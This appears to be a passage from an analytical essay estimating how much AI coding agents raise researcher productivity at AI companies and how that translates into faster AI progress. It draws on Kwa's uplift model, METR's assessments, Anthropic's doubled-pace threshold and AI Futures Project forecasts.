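The equations treat all code as equally valuable, though AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code for an expensive training run. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes work. If AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast, for example, high-stakes coding becomes 2.8 times as fast. The uplift then falls from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes before AI.

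Verbosity could lower the estimate further. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and others without, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83 to correct for this reduces the multiple of code output from 8 to 4.4. This correction alone brings the estimated uplift down to about 2 (2.09 with the simple formula and 1.84 to 2.08 with the split between low and high stakes).

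Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate "sketchy". Its confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57, which under the simple formula gives an uplift from 2.6 down to 1.8, and the estimate comes from models that are now well out of date. Two other datasets suggest a similar correction. At the firm where He and colleagues counted pull requests, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, a factor of 1.74. In the GitHub event study, lines per commit rose about fourfold among people who adopted interactive agents, but they also rose 2.3-fold among people who adopted Docker, which doesn't write code. Dividing the first increase by the second gives a factor of about 1.75. Both comparisons are crude, since a longer pull request may do more.

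The timing of the increase also limits how much of it verbosity can explain. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa has heard that later models are not much wordier. Even if that first increase was all padding, output has since risen by another factor of 3.2 (8/2.5), which by itself gives an uplift of 1.8. The argument is weaker if engineers have stopped reading what the agents write, because nobody would notice the code getting longer.

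Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's model allows for some of this, since extra code is worth less and less when σ is low. He also sets a lower limit on the value of these tasks by presuming they are worth at least the time people spend on them. With a 25-fold speedup, the extra code would then be worth at least 4% as much as code that people would have written anyway. This limit is low, so a large volume of such code could make M a very poor guide to real output.

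The floor no longer holds if people write code because they enjoy it. Suppose σ is 1 and AI makes coding 5.7 times as fast, but coding also grows from 50% to 70% of researchers' time because they enjoy working with agents. They write 5.7 × 1.4 = 8 times as much code and do 60% as much of everything else, so their uplift is √(8 × 0.6) = 2.2. Fitting Kwa's model to the same code count, speedup and time use would give a σ of 1.5 and an uplift of 2.86. Better records of how researchers spend their time therefore wouldn't be enough to solve this problem.

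Averages can also hide large differences between people. Kwa notes that the eightfold figure is a mean, though Anthropic describes it as the typical engineer's output. If a tenth of the staff wrote 53 times as much code as before and the rest wrote three times as much, the mean would still be eight, but the average uplift would be 2.3 instead of 2.8. OpenAI's spending data suggest that differences this large are possible, since AI use at the 90th percentile was almost ten times the median. Kwa is less worried about changes in who counts as an engineer. Sales staff who started coding would probably lower the average. Occasional contributors who stopped would raise it, but he doubts there are many.

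### Help with the rest of the job

All these estimates assume that AI doesn't make non-coding work more productive, which is too pessimistic. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. OpenAI's agents do better at several other kinds of work than at difficult coding. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

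Choosing what to research is different from coding. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with an AI agent.

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgment by asking it what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. In April 2026, another copy of Claude judged the suggestion from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Benchmarks are not yet a good substitute for this kind of data. METR (2026) points out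 that most tests of AI research ability have no human baseline, and that agents might solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, for example, thinks a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6.

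An uplift of about 2 seems a better central estimate for the second quarter of 2026, with a range from 1.5 to 3. The evidence for the verbosity correction is strong enough to include it. Adjusting for low-value code and enjoyment would lower the estimate further, while adjusting for help with other work would raise it, and there is no good reason to assume either adjustment is larger. Models have improved since then, so the figure for the end of the year is probably higher.

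### Is the elasticity 0.25 or at least 0.5?

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to estimate σ. If code and other work were perfect complements (σ = 0) and researchers had spent half their time on each, infinitely fast coding would let them do only twice as much other work. They would then need only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. With σ below 0.5, an eightfold increase would require a coding speedup of more than 23-fold and researchers who spend less than 17% of their time coding. Kwa finds both implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 from their data on GitHub developers.

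Kwa's σ measures how well code can replace everything else that contributes to research. The GitHub estimate measures how well the output of one stage of software production can replace effort at the next, such as how far extra commits can make up for less work on assembling and checking a pull request. Code can't do much to replace that work, but a researcher with enough computing power can sometimes run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. So σ could well be higher in research than in releasing software.

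The two models also make opposite assumptions about people's time. In Kwa's model, researchers move their hours to wherever they are most useful. Demirer and colleagues hold effort at later stages fixed because they could not solve the full problem with a simple formula, and they call this a significant simplification. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast, coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and σ is 0.25. Her research output rises by a factor of 1.26 if she keeps her old schedule and by a factor of 1.95 if she moves her time to its best use.

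But in the second case she writes only 2.8 times as much code, because more would be of little use to her. So if σ were 0.25, Anthropic's eightfold increase would mean either that coding became about 270 times as fast and people moved nearly all their time to other work, or that coding became about eight times as fast and people kept their old schedules. The uplift would be 2.5 if they moved their time and only 1.26 if they kept their schedules.

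A 270-fold speedup is hard to believe, but the other explanation also has a problem. With σ at 0.25 and eight times as much code, an hour of planning or review would be worth about 500 times as much as an hour of coding. People would probably notice a difference that large, even if they love coding. Some delay in adjusting is more likely. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

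Kwa's lower limit on σ depends heavily on the eightfold increase being real. The table shows what a σ of 0.25 would require for smaller increases, if researchers do move their time.

| Real increase in code | Coding speedup needed | Time still spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 270 | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 4.4 | 31 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 20% | 1.9 |

If Rush's example is right and real output rose only 2.5 times, a sixfold coding speedup and a fifth of the working week spent on code are both believable, so σ could be 0.25 in research too. But the GitHub estimate is weak, because the same values fit the results for Docker almost as well as those for autocomplete. Neither number is settled, and the choice between them matters less for Anthropic's uplift in mid-2026 than how much of the extra code is real output and whether people have changed how they divide their time.

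Anthropic could settle much of this by collecting its own data. It could have agents and engineers write code for the same features and compare the length, which would give a direct correction for verbosity. Timing engineers on a fixed set of coding tasks with and without AI would give g, and work diaries would show whether coding's share of the week has changed. These measurements wouldn't show whether people use their time well. To find out, the company could give randomly chosen teams an extra reviewer for a few months and count how many of their improvements end up in the next model. If σ is low and review is holding research back, those teams should contribute many more improvements than the others.

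## From researcher output to the pace of AI progress

If AI tools doubled the output of every researcher at an AI company, its models would probably not improve twice as fast. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and they share a limited number of chips. With twice as many ideas and the same chips, they would have to delay some tests or run them at a smaller scale. Forecasters therefore reduce the gain in researcher output when they use it to estimate how much faster AI will progress. One simple rule converts the 26% gain from the company trials into about 7% faster progress.

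### A rule for labour and computing power

Kwa takes the rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety:

research speedup = (labour factor)^0.55 × (computing factor)^0.45

The labour factor is researcher uplift, and the computing factor is the growth in computing power. This is again the Cobb-Douglas function, with researchers and chips as the two inputs. To isolate the effect of AI tools, a forecaster sets the computing factor to 1, assuming the company would have bought the same chips without them.

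The last section converted the trials' 26% gain into an uplift of 1.12 in researcher output, assuming that researchers spend half their time coding. Raising that uplift to the power 0.55 gives a speedup in AI progress of about 1.07. For Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, the uplift is 2.83 and the speedup is 1.77. Doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

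| Increase in code | Researcher uplift | AI progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (company trials) | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 1.8 (autocomplete and agents at ordinary companies) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| 4.4 (Anthropic, corrected for wordy code) | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 8 (Anthropic, as reported) | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 12.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The last section's central estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was an uplift of 2, with a range of 1.5 to 3. This gives a speedup of 1.46, with a range of 1.25 to 1.83.

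Growth in computing power also increases research input, and this increase is easy to credit to AI tools by mistake. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 (3^0.45). In one of his examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.52, so research input grows 5.1-fold. AI tools contribute only a factor of 2 to that growth, and computing power contributes a factor of 2.5.

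The rule may also overstate how much the tools speed up AI progress, because it covers only research. Models improve partly because companies train them on more chips, and faster researchers don't directly speed that up. If larger training runs accounted for half of all improvement, a research speedup of 1.77 would raise the overall pace only 1.39-fold, and research would have to run three times as fast to double the overall pace.

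### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

Greenblatt's exponents are a judgment, and others are reasonable. With 0.4 for labour, Anthropic's 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.52, and with 0.7 it gives 2.07. A more important assumption is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, equals 1. The pass-through formula from the section on released software allows other values. With θ = 0.55, it gives these speedups:

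| σ | Uplift of 1.12 | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 12 | Unlimited uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.69 | 3.0 | 11 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.77 | 3.9 | no limit | 3.5 |

The value of σ makes no practical difference for the small uplift from autocomplete, but it matters a great deal for the larger uplifts that staff at Anthropic now report.

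Some evidence on σ comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 they considered a scenario in which computing power kept growing at its usual rate, but 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the labour. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

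Greenblatt's rule gives 42 (900^0.55), well above their range. Lowering σ to a value between 0.5 and 0.9 could reconcile the two, as could assuming that extra copies are worth much less than extra speed. If only the 30-fold speed counts, the rule gives 6.5, well within the range.

The interviewees' reasons are more useful than their numbers. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. But they also said researchers could learn more from the same chips by stopping failing runs early, catching subtle bugs before a run starts, and testing more ideas on small models, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. They disagreed about how much this would help, and the interviews can't settle the question because they covered only five people from Forethought's own professional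 networks and took place before coding agents existed.

In a small experiment, METR had AI agents, whose labour is cheap, try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds and ran so many tests that computing power made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. If σ were 1, computing's share of the cost would stay the same however cheap labour became, so a share this high may mean that σ is below 1. This is weak evidence, because METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of computing power, and nobody measured the share for human contestants.

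### Limits on working in parallel

Coding agents add labour mostly by working in parallel, which may be worth less than the same labour from one faster researcher. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models leave this out. A second robot factory doubles output, but a second research team adds no new algorithm if it discovers the same one as the first. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be split into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time and whose results they can then combine.

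Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be fully split into parallel work. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one much shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. AI agents have an advantage in this coordination because a new one can start with all the information the others have, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

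An output count can therefore overstate the labour factor in the research chain. If a researcher's ten agents produce eight times the code, some of that code may test ideas that another team's agents are already testing. Nobody has measured how much of the code is duplicated in this way. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as NanoGPT, and recording when extra agents stop adding much.

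### Does the slowest step cap the gain?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) names three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The coding trials provide evidence on AI's productivity, but only for coding tasks. Forecasters disagree mainly about the strength of the bottlenecks.

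Sceptics usually start from Amdahl's law, which implies that if one step takes a tenth of the total time and doesn't get faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Adding agents doesn't help with a step they do badly. If agents can't identify which experiments are worth running, a thousand fast ones will mostly run poor experiments, and people will still have to choose.

The best reply is that this limit lasts only while a human step remains. Once AI is at least as good as the best researchers at every part of the job, and thinks 30 times as fast, all the thinking speeds up. When labour gets cheap, people also move to projects that need a lot of it and few chips, such as improving prompts, data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

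That reply answers the objection about human skills better than the one about chips, which would still be scarce after full automation. Epoch AI describes evidence that some of the most valuable ideas show their full benefit only at large scale. In one set of experiments, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. Researchers limited to the small run would have badly underestimated it. If most progress comes from ideas like that, adding researchers without adding chips will produce much less of it.

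The experiments behind this argument were tiny, and applying them to modern models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. Its author leans towards the view that the need for chips will prevent runaway acceleration but doesn't rule it out.

For a forecast covering 2026 and 2027, the tasks AI can't yet do are a poor guide to the maximum speedup in AI progress, because AI keeps becoming able to do more of them. A limit based on chips is more durable, but nobody knows whether it is closer to a 2-fold or a 20-fold speedup.

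### Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace

AI companies have begun to use the AI progress speedup in their safety rules. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Before reaching this threshold, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

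In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. As Kwa points out, this is consistent with a researcher uplift above 2, because by Greenblatt's rule doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the claim.

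The company's estimates then rose quickly. Its August risk report still placed its models below the early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 in late September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's November assessment gave 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speedup between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

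METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Improvement since October 2025 looked faster partly because METR could include three unreleased models. Including them is also why METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card.

The estimate's statistical interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the choice of method adds uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index favors tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly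 doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The April system card counted only a doubling caused by AI itself, so 1.7 falls a little short, although the uncertainty easily includes 2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't recalculate the 80%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's response: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

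The result fits the research chain fairly well. Under Greenblatt's rule, a speedup of 1.7 requires an uplift of 2.6. That is plausible for October if uplift was about 2 in the spring. But the chain has so many adjustable parts that it could have fitted most results between 1.2 and 2.

METR's estimate also helps narrow the range of σ. If σ were 0.25, the speedup could never exceed 1.3, the bottom of METR's range. Values of 0.5 and 1 both remain possible, depending on how accurate the staff's reports are. Even the sixfold uplift they reported for Mythos 5, half of October's figure, would give a speedup of 2.7 if σ is 1 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. So either the staff greatly overestimate their gains, or they are right and a lack of chips is already limiting the speedup.

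The two explanations lead to very different forecasts for 2027. If chips are the constraint and σ is 0.5, the pace is already close to its maximum of 2.2 times the old one. If the staff are overestimating, the pace could still rise a lot. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which favours the second explanation. But it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

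### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress. Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. They usually score the model by its log-perplexity, or loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

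Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean AI progress became seven times as fast. Pretraining at OpenAI had barely improved for years. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the gains came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, so the recent rate is a little under three times the average. The relation between loss and ability may also change, since OpenAI expects small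 improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as loss approaches its unknown minimum.

The sudden drop has a simple explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research to a much larger supply of chips. The post cites an OpenAI executive who described one model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once.

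In a footnote, OpenAI similarly credits the drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The loss curve is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving faster, but weak evidence that coding tools are the reason.

### Why coding tools don't get all the credit

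Every measure of output also reflects things other than coding tools. A company's models can improve faster because it hired more people, bought better data, found a good idea or used more chips, and all of these may happen in the same year that it gets better coding agents. METR is confident that Anthropic's training computing power didn't start growing faster, which removes one explanation for the acceleration that began in late 2025. But METR also thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI in those first months. A forecaster who credits the whole change since October 2025 to AI tools would therefore overstate their early effect.

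Timing can be misleading when explaining why AI progress sped up. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capabilities when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. During the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Interactive coding agents weren't yet widespread, so they can't have caused much of the acceleration. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not been training their models for such conditions, so a faster rise in benchmark scores may partly reflect what companies chose to train on.

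Coding accounts for only some of AI's contribution. Models also write training data, grade other models' answers, monitor training runs and analyze results. The 1.7 for Anthropic covers all of this work, including coding, while the eightfold increase in code covers only coding.

A forecaster who uses staff reports of higher productivity to decide how much of the acceleration AI caused can't then cite the acceleration as independent proof that the staff were right.

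After reviewing estimates that range from 1.1 to 300, Epoch AI guesses that better algorithms and data multiply training efficiency by about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The company trials imply 7% faster progress, which would raise the 10 to about 11.7 (10^1.07), a change too small to detect in data this poor. No one has properly tested the first half of the chain, from autocomplete to 7%, against results, and probably no one ever will.

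### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses coding uplift in its forecasts. It models when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. At first the group forecast this milestone from the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead adopted coding uplift as their favourite method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the level expected of an automated coder.

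Suppose AI makes engineers twice as productive today (an uplift of 2) and (uplift − 1) doubles every six months. Uplift then reaches 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after 18 months. If today's true uplift is only 1.5, each of these dates slips by six months. If it is 2, a forecaster who mistakenly used the trials' 1.26 as today's figure would predict each level about a year too late. The doubling time matters more in the long run. If it is nine months instead of six, reaching 9 takes 27 months instead of 18. A single trial gives a starting level but no information about the doubling time.

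METR's November report upset these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read it as a speedup from AI of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November a chance of under 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They reached this view by several methods:

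| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Running the full model, keeping only simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

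The methods agree to within about a year and a half, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of them are wrong at once. The full model also predicts slower progress when Lifland and colleagues condition it on a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

Filtering the simulations by a speedup of 1.7 is also risky because METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. When a measurement is that uncertain and very unlikely under the model, a sensible estimate lies somewhere between the measurement and the model's prediction. Treating 1.7 as exact discards most of the information in the model. METR calls its analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary, and it published quickly because it considered the matter urgent.

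Others accept the direction of the update but not its size. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, who is more doubtful, points out that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. This is stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation than against a speedup of 1.7, which doesn't require reliable agents.

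### An estimate that changes as models improve

In the economic chain, a coding tool lowers the cost of software but stays the same unless its maker improves it. In the research chain, faster research produces a better model, which raises researcher uplift and so speeds up research again. An estimate of uplift therefore starts to go out of date as soon as researchers begin using the next model.

The table shows how many years' worth of old-pace progress the company makes if it starts with a speedup of 1.7 and each year's worth of that progress multiplies uplift by 1.5.

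| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup stays at 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Uplift keeps growing, σ = 1 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Uplift keeps growing, σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

If labour can make up for scarce chips (σ = 1), a forecast that holds the speedup fixed is a fifth too low after one year and almost half too low after two. If it can't, holding the speedup fixed works reasonably well, because the chip shortage keeps the feedback loop from accelerating. So σ largely determines whether a forecaster can use today's speedup for a two-year forecast, although it made no difference to the calculation for autocomplete.

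The factor of 1.5 is an illustration, and keeping it constant is generous because easy improvements come first and each later one usually takes more effort. Economists summarize this with the return to research, which is 1 if doubling all the research done so far also doubles efficiency. Research done entirely by AI would keep accelerating even without more chips if the return were above 1, but would slow down if it were below 1. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and most come from models that leave out the role of larger training runs.

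Trammell adds that a return above 1 isn't enough, because the methods for dividing work among researchers also have to improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the loop accelerates as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, the loop still accelerates, but later. If they improve only enough to support steady growth, automation raises the pace of progress once and the acceleration stops.

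The forecasts have quickly gone out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027.
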